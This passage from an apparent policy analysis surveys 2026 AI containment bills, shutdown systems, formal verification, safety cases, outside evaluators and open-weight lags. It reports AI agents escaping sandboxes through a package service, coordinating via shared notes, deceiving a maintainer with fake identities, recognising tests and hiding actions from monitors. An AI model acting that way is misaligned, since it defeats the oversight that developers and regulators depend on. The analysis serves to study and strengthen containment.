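Suppose a company publishes a model's weights and also earns $500 million a year by selling access to the model on its own servers. An emergency order could make the company stop selling access, but it could not make anyone else delete a downloaded copy, because the order binds only "the covered entity at issue".

The revenue test would apply separately to each cloud company that hosts a model. If ten companies each earned $100 million a year from the same model, the bill would cover none of them, even though the model brought in $1 billion a year in total. A university or hobbyist running a copy for non-commercial purposes would be exempt. The developer would have to notify users of the order as far as practicable, but it often does not know who they are.

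The bill addresses published weights only indirectly, by requiring CISA to consider "the manner in which the model weights of such technology are made available" when it updates the definitions. The agency could use this to cover smaller hosting companies, or to exempt open developers because they cannot recall what they have published. If it instead required developers to be able to switch off every copy, it would in effect ban publication, the same problem that led California to narrow SB 1047.

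A model that had copied itself to someone else's server would also keep running after its developer obeyed a shutdown order. In that case, the most useful part of the bill is the requirement to report unauthorized access to weights, provided the company notices the access and acts well before the 15-day deadline.

### Rival bills and proposals since mid-November

Lieu's bill allows an order only after an incident. The Frontier Act, introduced in July by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would let the government act before one. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains that the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill also sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day and requires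 the largest developers to hire independent assessors licensed by the government.

The main dispute over the Frontier Act concerns state law. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would keep stronger state laws in force, but a week later Broadband Breakfast found no matching bill text. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a separate Senate draft that would also override state laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models.

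Discussing a blueprint that OpenAI published in June, Khan (2026) argues in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that a strong federal law could reasonably replace weaker state ones, but that the timing matters. Congress can displace state laws as soon as it passes a statute, whereas agreed ways to measure loss of control do not exist yet and may take years to develop. If Congress displaced state laws before those measures existed, developers would for some time face no working state or federal rules.

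A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. It would suspend work on advanced AI until regulators had set safety requirements, and would permanently ban "superintelligence", according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Executives who broke the law could go to prison for decades. Sanders said in early December that he would revive the bill in January. The ban would help with containment by forbidding anyone to build superintelligence, but regulators would need to decide when a model that beats people at some tasks had surpassed them in general.

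Two developers published plans on 30 November. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally. He also proposed letting the government block models that fail independent tests, and suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Assessments before internal use would cover the unreleased models that Lieu's bill may miss.

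OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, which developers could raise as safeguards improved. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether a developer could reliably monitor its model's behaviour. OpenAI mentioned the competitive disadvantage of pausing its own work in September as a reason for common standards. This argument is self-interested but fair, because a company that contains its models carefully loses ground to any rival that doesn't.

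### What binds developers

None of these bills had become law by early December, and the arrangements the White House had put in place by then were voluntary for developers.

| Response | Stage in early December 2026 | Whom it binds | Goal it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | Nobody yet; large providers of hosted models if enacted | Containment |
| Frontier Act | In a House committee | Nobody yet; frontier developers if enacted | Both |
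| Executive Order 14409 | In effect since June | Federal agencies, not developers | Non-proliferation, by testing models before public release |
| White House accord | Signed on 29 September | Nobody; six companies have made voluntary commitments | Either, depending on what the auditors examine |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | A proposal without a bill | Nobody; advanced developers and defence contractors if enacted | Both |
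| Martin and Kelly's model | A published proposal | Nobody | Mainly containment |
| US–China dialogue | Agreed in September | No published text binds either government | Containment |

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, before the July incidents. It gave the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the Treasury 60 days to design both a classified process for identifying the most capable models and a review in which developers may give federal evaluators access to a model for up to 30 days before its public release. The NSA's director alone decides which models qualify. According to the AI Central newsletter article *Thinking Outside the Box*, a developer may not know where the threshold is until its model has crossed it, because the criteria are secret. The order forbids officials to treat the review as a licence.

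Officials finished the framework by the beginning of August but had still not published it in September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results, or even disclose whether a company took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, disclosed that the company had submitted its Astra model, and he called the process productive. The non-profit Protect Democracy has sued to obtain the framework, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026). There may be good reasons to keep the tests secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them, but there seems to be less reason to keep the public from knowing which models the government has reviewed.

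The review can help with non-proliferation because a warning in those 30 days comes while the developer can still restrict a hosted model or decide not to publish weights. It helps much less with containment because a developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it. The research model behind most of the July attack had not been publicly released, so it would not have triggered a review.

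OpenAI's June blueprint called for a mandatory evaluation before release, but the evaluator could not block the model, and the developer could release it if the evaluation was not finished by a deadline. Anthropic's proposal was much stricter. Khan notes that it was modelled on aviation safety and would let the government block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests.

The accord of 29 September is also voluntary. Trump signed it with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. It relies largely on internal and external auditors to assess safety and leaves room for later regulation, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). External auditors could help with containment if they examined sandboxes and internal use as well as finished products. But the government cannot penalise signatories for breaking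 the accord, which does not cover other developers.

### Hazard levels and embedded examiners

The November proposal *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) calls for binding federal standards. It names no author or organisation, so it is hard to judge how much political support it has.

The proposal has three parts. First, the standards agency NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly define hazard levels for AI models, each with required safeguards. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Officials would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months. The approach is based on the Energy Department's nuclear hazard categories and on laboratory biosafety levels, which require stricter precautions for more dangerous pathogens.

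Under the second part, federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, as bank examiners do in large financial institutions. With full access to facilities and models, they would check during development whether safeguards matched the risk and protected the model from theft and misuse. Finally, AI for high-risk military and intelligence work would have to meet standards like those for weapons. Defence contractors would have to disclose known risks and serious incidents, and companies that knowingly concealed serious risks could face civil liability.

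This proposal serves both goals more evenly than Lieu's bill, because its examiners would look at theft as well as loss of control. They would also be present while a company tested an unreleased model. If examiners had been at OpenAI in May, someone outside the company would have had a chance to see the first warnings.

The analogy with pathogens is imperfect because a laboratory can usually look up a known pathogen's required biosafety level, whereas a new model's abilities are uncertain until someone tests it, and further training can change them. Six months also looks optimistic for loss of control, which, as Khan points out, has no agreed method of measurement. More basically, the framework does not state whether an examiner who found inadequate safeguards could stop training or block release. Its penalties appear only in the part about defence, so it is unclear what a company without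 military contracts would risk by ignoring its examiner. The framework also does not discuss published weights.

*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026), published in November on the legal website Just Security, argues that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. Constraints on development would apply to models before release, which neither Lieu's bill nor the executive order clearly does. If Martin and Kelly are right, governments could also check one another's compliance, which an international agreement would need even more than a domestic law would.

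### The dialogue between the United States and China

The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China called dialogue with the United States an important pathway for advancing AI (Anadolu Agency, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026).

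Before travelling to Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States wanted to avoid misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control, and set up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. He also said neither side should have illusions about their differences, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

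After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the administration's preferred term for AI.) An unwritten understanding is hard to verify, and the two governments could later disagree about what it covered. Trump has also said that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of the technology, so a binding treaty looks unlikely under his presidency.

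These aims concern containment much more than proliferation, which the United States tries to limit in China's case through its chip controls.

The incident channel could be useful even without a treaty. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese network during a test, Chinese officials might mistake it for an attack by the US government, and a prompt explanation could prevent retaliation. But the US government can only explain an incident it knows about. In July, OpenAI itself took a week after the attack ended to connect its agents with the breach, and no federal law written for AI requires a developer to tell the government when it finds out.

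## How containment could be verified

An inspector can check whether a model is contained only after someone has defined containment for that system. Under Babcock and colleagues' definition, containment requires sound observations and no unauthorized tampering, but the definition does not specify what the operator has authorized. A regulator could address this by asking the developer for four written claims about a named system in a named setting.

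| Claim | A version an inspector could check | How to try to disprove it | A case from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system may act on | Agents in this run can use only the listed files and services, and cannot message each other | Have a capable model try to reach the internet or another agent | OpenAI's agents left each other notes in a package service |
| Who can reach it | Only the listed accounts and programs can send the model requests | Compare the list with the access records; try a cancelled key | Criminals resold access to hosted models with stolen keys |
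| Where its weights are | Copies exist only on the listed machines | Search storage for other copies; review outbound traffic | Six days after locking down a model family, OpenAI found another saved version in use |
| How fast the operator can stop it | The model produces nothing more than 35 seconds after a stop order | Order stops without warning and time them | Staff at OpenAI could have stopped a test in June but let it run |

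The developer would have to renew these claims whenever the system changed, because one new shared service can make any of them false. It would also have to make all four, because if a thief copied the weights, the other three claims would still be true of the original system.

### Timing a shutdown

Speed is the easiest claim to test because it is stated as a number. The 35-second figure comes from OpenAI's *Control Room*, which describes a system the company introduced in November 2026 to track and stop models across its research computers. Each research job gets an identifier. When a job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue, as Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs*. After a stop order, Control Room denies permission. The delay arises because the software reuses recent permissions for a short time instead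 of checking again for every request. If Control Room fails, every request is refused, which an inspector could confirm by switching it off.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the 35 seconds start with the order to shut down rather than the misbehaviour. Detection and the decision to act can take much longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that, under rules OpenAI announced in August, monitors should raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. Staff should then pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. A model could therefore run for just over an hour after a concern surfaces, even if everyone followed the rules.

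OpenAI's staff responded faster in a real case. On 20 September, a model in training reached the live internet through a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

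A job can keep running after it loses access to the model. If an agent has already written a script that sends files to an outside server, stopping the agent does not stop the script. An inspector should record when the model produces its last output and when the job last affects anything outside itself. If 59 surprise drills all finished within the time limit, the inspector could be 95% confident that at least 95% of stops meet it, provided the drills resemble real emergencies. CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no independent measurements, and no figures on how often it has used the system.

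### Formal proof

Testing a boundary can reveal a hole but cannot show that there are none. A mathematical proof can, within limits that matter a great deal. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, applied formal verification to an agentic framework, the ordinary software that turns a model's output into actions such as opening a file. They chose PocketFlow, a deliberately small framework, and proceeded roughly as follows:

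1. They listed every kind of action the framework accepts. There are four.
2. They wrote a policy. The agent may read files only inside one folder, call only approved tools, and take only a limited number of steps.
3. They assumed nothing about the model. The proof treats it as a source that may request any action on the list at any moment, however clever or hostile the choice.
4. They proved that a simplified description of the framework obeys the policy for every possible sequence of requests.
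5. They proved that each step of a detailed description corresponds to a permitted step of the simplified one. If the two start out matched and every step keeps them matched, the detailed version obeys the policy too.

A program called Dafny checked the proofs and translated the verified code into Python, the language the framework runs in. The approach resembles the earlier example of a gate with two lights. It avoids the incomputability argument because nobody has to predict what the model will do.

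The guarantee holds only if everything the agent can do to the outside world passes through the listed actions and the description matches the running system. Moon and Varshney's proof does not cover timing, several processes running at once, or faults in the operating system or hardware. Dafny does not detect effects that bypass the interface, or a policy that leaves out something the people who wrote it cared about, so a verified system can still fail in either way.

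OpenAI's agents escaped in July by exploiting unknown flaws in a service that let them request software packages. If OpenAI had used a verified framework with a policy that allowed such requests, each request might have complied with the policy, so the proof could have been correct even though the agents reached the internet. A policy that forbade the service would have closed that route but made the test less useful.

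The guarantee also weakens quickly as the list of permitted actions gets broader. Many agents have a shell, which runs any command they write. If "run this command" is a permitted action, the framework can check that a command went to the shell, but the command's effects depend on what an arbitrary program does, so the halting problem applies again. The proof then provides almost no assurance of containment. A shell is hardest to do without for programming agents and hacking tests.

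Moon and Varshney rank methods by how many situations their guarantees cover. Red-teaming, monitoring and sandboxes rank lowest because the evidence for them covers only the situations someone tested. Training a model to behave well can at best support a claim about a stated range of inputs. Moon and Varshney's own method covers all four actions on its list. The ranking is fair as a measure of coverage but a poor guide to what a company should adopt first, since a proof about four actions may protect it less than a well-tested sandbox around everything else. They recommend using both proofs and sandboxes.

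The policy itself also needs checking. Moon and Varshney had Claude models write the formal descriptions, and added automatic checks to reject empty ones. In some runs, the descriptions passed every check even though part of the policy had become meaningless. The rule "every file the agent deleted was on the approved list" is true of any agent if the record of deletions is always empty, and this is essentially what went wrong. An inspector would have to read the policy and ask which real events could violate it. An agent could also comply with any such policy and still deceive people. When Mythos 5 pressed a maintainer through fake identities in the British tests, each message could have been a permitted action.

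### What clean test runs can show

Where no proof is available, a developer can run the system many times and count how often it breaks out. If the system breaks out with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no break-out in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n runs without a break-out, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the break-out rate is below about 3/n. To support a bound of 1 in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 runs without a break-out. One break-out in those 30,000 runs would raise the bound to roughly 1 in 6,300.

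Low break-out rates in tests provide limited reassurance. If each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking out, a developer that launches 50,000 agents should expect five break-outs. Small tests will also usually miss rare failures. Anthropic found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs. If that were the true rate, 10,000 independent runs would have about a 65% chance of showing none.

Runs are often not independent. OpenAI's agents shared a message board, and at AISI later agents picked up accounts that an earlier one had left. Suppose a developer makes its 30,000 runs in 300 batches of 100, and all the agents in a batch either find a way out together or don't. The developer then has only 300 independent pieces of evidence, and the bound is 1 in 100. Even a modest correlation of 0.1 within each batch reduces the evidence to the equivalent of about 2,750 independent runs, for a bound of about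 1 in 900. An inspector should therefore find out what the agents shared before considering the number of runs.

The calculation is even less reliable if the model can recognise tests, because it may behave well only when it thinks it is being watched. If it recognises nine tests in ten, only 3,000 of the 30,000 runs are evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the developer may not know which 3,000. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that the field lacks evaluation methods that stay reliable as models get better at recognising tests. A model can also mistake a real situation for a test, as when Mythos 5 attacked real systems partly because it had decided that they were simulated.

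OpenAI has proposed tracking how often models recognise tests, with thresholds above which training may not proceed. This is sensible, but the measurement is uncertain because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that monitoring is easier when a model states its intention to cheat.

Developers can also search for ways to escape instead of sampling ordinary behaviour. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from. One success shows that the boundary doesn't hold. A failed search is harder to interpret, because a newer model may succeed where current ones failed, and the 3/n rule doesn't account for attackers who improve.

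Developers can test monitors by replaying records of past incidents. When OpenAI ran the July records through its expanded system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the point at which the agents left their sandbox. Separately, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal sessions in which a model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. Such tests are useful for finding regressions, but the monitors were designed with knowledge of the incidents, and the agents in a recording cannot react to being caught.

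### Safety cases before training

Proofs and test counts each cover part of a system, and a safety case is supposed to combine this evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from industries where failures can kill people.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed asking for such arguments earlier, while a model is still in training. It says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or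 nuclear power will be hard.

Under the guidelines, developers should attack their own sandboxes with partly trained versions of the model and test every service the model could access. They should store agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them, and have an alert system that can pause a run automatically. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that the automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. Otherwise training might teach the model to write reasoning that earns a high grade, and monitors would lose a source of evidence. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside the company or by customers.

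A safety case for the July test might have started from the claim that no agent could affect a computer outside OpenAI's research cluster. It would have had to list the connections out of the cluster, including the package service, and give reasons for thinking that agents could not escape through them. This would at least have given reviewers a specific claim to challenge. They might still have missed the flaw. The September escape was through a route that OpenAI had overlooked, even though an attack two months earlier had made it look for such routes.

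The method's weakness is that the developer writes the argument and wants it to reach a particular conclusion. In his newsletter post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the proposal would be enough but thinks that full implementation would be far better than current practice. By November OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. Its own Safety Advisory Group may review the company's safety decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, but no public authority has to approve anything.

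OpenAI's safety-case rule for training is a company policy, so OpenAI can change it whenever it likes. The rule is not in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote for the Californian and European laws. That framework applies to models OpenAI has deployed externally and only in some cases to internal ones. California can penalise a large developer for breaking its published framework, so the state could probably enforce the rule if OpenAI added it to that document.

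### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators can test a developer's argument if they have enough access. METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. They saw internal code and documents and talked to some technical staff, but had company escorts and used company devices that never left the premises. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors.

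This is good evidence that outsiders find things insiders miss. The public learned much less than OpenAI, which received a 61-page report. The evaluators published a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and they could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not checked, so the only evidence for the fixes is OpenAI's own statement.

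In September Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The agreements that OpenAI signed on 16 November with four organisations offer less. Their assignments, as set out in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, are:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would notice.
- METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
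- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings.

These assignments deal mostly with the model's conduct and the company's ability to notice it. None focuses mainly on whether the network boundary holds or where the weights are, so the assignments would support only part of the four claims.

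Apollo's terms are the best documented. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo's team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This is an improvement on the summer pilot because readers will at least know where evidence is missing.

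Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with any employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Companies have reason to be cautious, because evaluators could carry secrets to a rival. But the June alert reached staff who misunderstood it, and an outsider is most likely to hear about such a misunderstanding from an employee who is not on the list.

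OpenAI can end a voluntary arrangement, but an audit duty such as the one in Illinois is harder to escape. That audit mainly checks a company against its own framework, so requiring every framework to contain the four claims, with numbers, would make the audit a test of containment at little extra cost.

Courts can also force disclosure, but only after something has gone wrong. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. That number depends heavily on what he counts as an incident. The lawsuit may require OpenAI to produce records that no assessor could have published.

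### Agreeing on a measure

Inspectors at different companies also need to measure the same thing. OpenAI's November proposal for limits on superintelligence would tie safeguards to capability thresholds, measured partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a model that always gives it one in five has a perplexity of 5.

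OpenAI published its models' scores over time to encourage a common measure. But the scores come from the company's private code, so outsiders cannot verify them. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that scores from different laboratories are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its model became considerably better at escaping. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

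Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that OpenAI has separately called for international standards that define high-quality safety evidence. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have planned a joint standards body for early 2027. Shared definitions would help inspectors, but companies that define the evidence used to judge them will be tempted to choose evidence they already have.

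### Verification between states

Governments trust one another less than regulators trust companies, and a state can hide a project in ways that a company under its jurisdiction cannot. Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists 28 ways to check compliance with an international agreement banning certain AI research, without settling which research it should ban. Some of these mechanisms would also help verify containment. His remarks allow a rough comparison of how ready and how intrusive they are, although he does not score them on either.

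| Mechanism | What inspectors would see | Readiness | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower channels | What a person chooses to report | Straightforward to set up | Someone has to know and speak |
| Short-notice inspections | Premises, files and computers | A chemical weapons treaty has the right; no state has used it | Inspectors must know where to look |
| Resident auditors | Daily work inside a declared laboratory | American nuclear plants have had them since 1978 | They see nothing of a secret laboratory |
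| Automated code review | Possibly only a list of violations | Similar tools exist for finding bugs | Proving that the review covered all the code |
| Monitoring of requests and answers | Users' text, read mainly by software | Companies already do this for themselves | Proving to outsiders that nothing escaped the monitor |
| Classifying chip activity | Signals such as power and memory use | Needs more research | Forbidden and permitted work can look alike |
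| Chips that run only approved models | Which model a chip is running | Needs substantial research | Similar controls on copied films and music have a poor record |

An advantage of the chip-based checks is that they need not expose much. A data centre's power consumption might help inspectors distinguish training from ordinary use without revealing anybody's conversations. But if the agreement allows some training and forbids the rest, power readings are not enough, and inspectors need to see code or data. Scher suggests having software examine these and report only apparent violations. Each government would then have to trust the software and be confident that nobody had tricked it.

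Small projects are even harder to find. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic advances used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100 chips, or their equivalent, to develop. That is about 1% of the capacity at which the American chip rule of November 2026 requires a licence. He knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. Larger experiments are easier to find, and researchers often need them because many ideas that work at small scale fail at large scale. Inspectors could also bar a secret project from using its discoveries on the big, monitored machines.

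Intelligence services could also look for violations by monitoring people with AI expertise. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of the number of people able to advance frontier AI, few enough for the services to watch the most likely offenders. This would no longer work if AI systems came to do the research themselves, because a secret project would then need chips but hardly any people. Scher considers hidden data centres the hardest problem and is unsure how easy verification would be.

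He also warns that governments could use these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. That risk is much greater with software that records everything on a researcher's work computer than with whistleblower channels. An agreement would be easier to defend if it limited such software to a few declared laboratories instead of applying it to every university.

### Scoring national rules

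*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* offers a way to compare what governments have promised. Published in August 2026, it covers the European Union and seven countries, including China and the United States. It examines all of each government's laws, strategies and guidance, because a voluntary document may describe a precaution in detail while a binding law barely mentions it. Reviewers score each point on a fixed scale and record the provision that supports the score.

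The containment criterion gives its top mark for comprehensive restrictions on systems that cannot be "adequately" contained, so it measures the strength of the rule rather than whether systems are actually contained. A country could do well on that criterion by banning all uncontainable systems, even if it employed nobody able to recognise one. To address this, the framework separately assesses whether institutions can carry out their commitments, but it explicitly does not estimate the success of enforcement. It would be more useful for containment if it also examined whether the law defines "adequately" by claims that an inspector could test, and who has the right to test them.

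### Published weights

All of these methods need a known operator who controls the system. Publishing the weights removes that condition, so none of the four claims can be verified. Anyone who downloads a copy decides what it may act on and who may reach it. Inspectors cannot show that a list of copies is complete, and the developer cannot promise to stop copies it does not know about. A proof about one agentic framework does not apply when a user connects the same weights to a shell.

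The developer can still provide some evidence before release, such as tests of how dangerous the model became when a well-funded team removed its safeguards and trained it for harm. But such tests give only a lower limit on what others might achieve, since they may have better methods or more time. Scher notes that nobody can yet establish an upper limit on a model's capabilities.

Restricting chips to approved models might stop some copies from running, but only where the chips are inspected. A model with 120 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up about 60 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a single H100. An inspector could verify that a particular university keeps its copy in a secure sandbox, but no method can verify that everyone else with a copy does the same. Containment of stolen weights can't be verified either, and the developer may not know that they were stolen.

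## Weighing the goals against innovation and open publication, 2026

Nobody can verify that published weights are contained, so a government that fears a particular ability can either prepare for the day when open-weight models acquire it or try to postpone that day. The value of either approach depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Postponement also has a downside, because many people rely on downloadable models.

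### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones on this index by an average of four months, or 8 points. That is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of its findings, put the lag for October 2025 at around three months, so the overall lag does not seem to be shrinking.

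Open models are probably further behind in hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares the release dates of open and closed models that perform about equally well. On 70 short hacking tasks, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, from June, matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February. AISI also ran longer attacks on simulated company networks, including one of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in these attacks as Claude Opus 4.5, from the previous November. The lag was four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. AISI considers the longer attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and its simulated networks have no defenders.

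Later results suggest the lag in hacking has stopped narrowing, at least for now. In October, Epoch AI estimated the lag at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its index of hacking ability. AISI and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed far behind the leading American models, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

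All these figures are rough. A post on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, found that public benchmarks may understate the gap by a factor of almost two, judging by private benchmarks that developers cannot train for. But the private results may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose copies may perform worse than the originals. AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate open models because it did not tune its methods to them. For hacking, four to seven months is a reasonable working range, though a year would not be very surprising.

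### What the lag is worth

Suppose a closed American model first acquires some dangerous ability in January. Left alone, a Chinese developer would publish the weights of a model with the same ability in June, an American developer would do so in August, and a developer in a third country the following January. The dates are invented, but they show what a restriction can achieve:

- If only the United States forbids publication, the ability still becomes public in June, and the ban has bought no time.
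- If only China forbids it, the ability becomes public in August, two months later.
- If both forbid it, the ability becomes public the following January, seven months later.

A ban by one country can delay the open release of a frontier model by about the length of the lag, but only if one of its own developers would otherwise have published such a model at once. In the example, an American company that meant to publish in January would have been five months ahead of the Chinese release. American companies have not been publishing their frontier models this way. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored about 141 on Epoch's index in August 2025, while a Qwen model published the month before scored 146, and by April 2026 Kimi K2.6 had reached 152. Since Chinese models lead among open models, an American ban alone would now cause little or no delay. A joint restriction could cause a much longer delay than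 the sum of the delays from each country's ban alone.

The most important recent case began in April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever measured. A lag of four to seven months would put open-weight equivalents between August and November. GLM-5.3 came out in August, and if Epoch measures its lag of six to seven months from that release, the model performed like the best closed models of January or February, before the April jump. The lag for this level of hacking ability was therefore probably longer than average. AISI had warned that its July figures did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump.

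During the interval, defenders can use the closed model to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything comparable. How much this helps depends on how fast owners install the repairs. If they update half of the remaining vulnerable machines each month, about 6% are still vulnerable after four months and under 1% after seven. If they update only a quarter each month, those figures are 32% and 13%.

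Security fixes can also help attackers. Firefox's source code is public, so anyone can read a fix before the update containing it reaches users. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. To use the interval well, software makers therefore have to ship fixes sooner after publishing them, as well as find more flaws.

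The developer of an open model can also help. Z.AI carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities before it published GLM-5.3, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. This approach is harder to apply in biology. Companies that sell synthetic DNA might be able to tighten their customer checks in a few months, but that is hardly enough time to develop and stockpile a vaccine.

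### What people get from open weights

Hugging Face's response to the July attack is the best-known example of openness helping a defender. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the company used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 after closed models blocked its analysis of the attackers' code. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the AI safety group SaferAI, calls this overstated. He thinks attackers such as ransomware gangs, which can change their tactics in a week, adapt faster than defenders such as hospitals.

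The Hugging Face case is good evidence that a defender needs at least one capable model that no provider can switch off or filter in an emergency. A closed provider could approve defenders in advance, but that would not help an organisation that had not applied before the attack. The case is much weaker evidence for publishing every future model. GLM-5.2 was already public and months behind the frontier, so Hugging Face could still have used it under a rule that restricted only more dangerous models.

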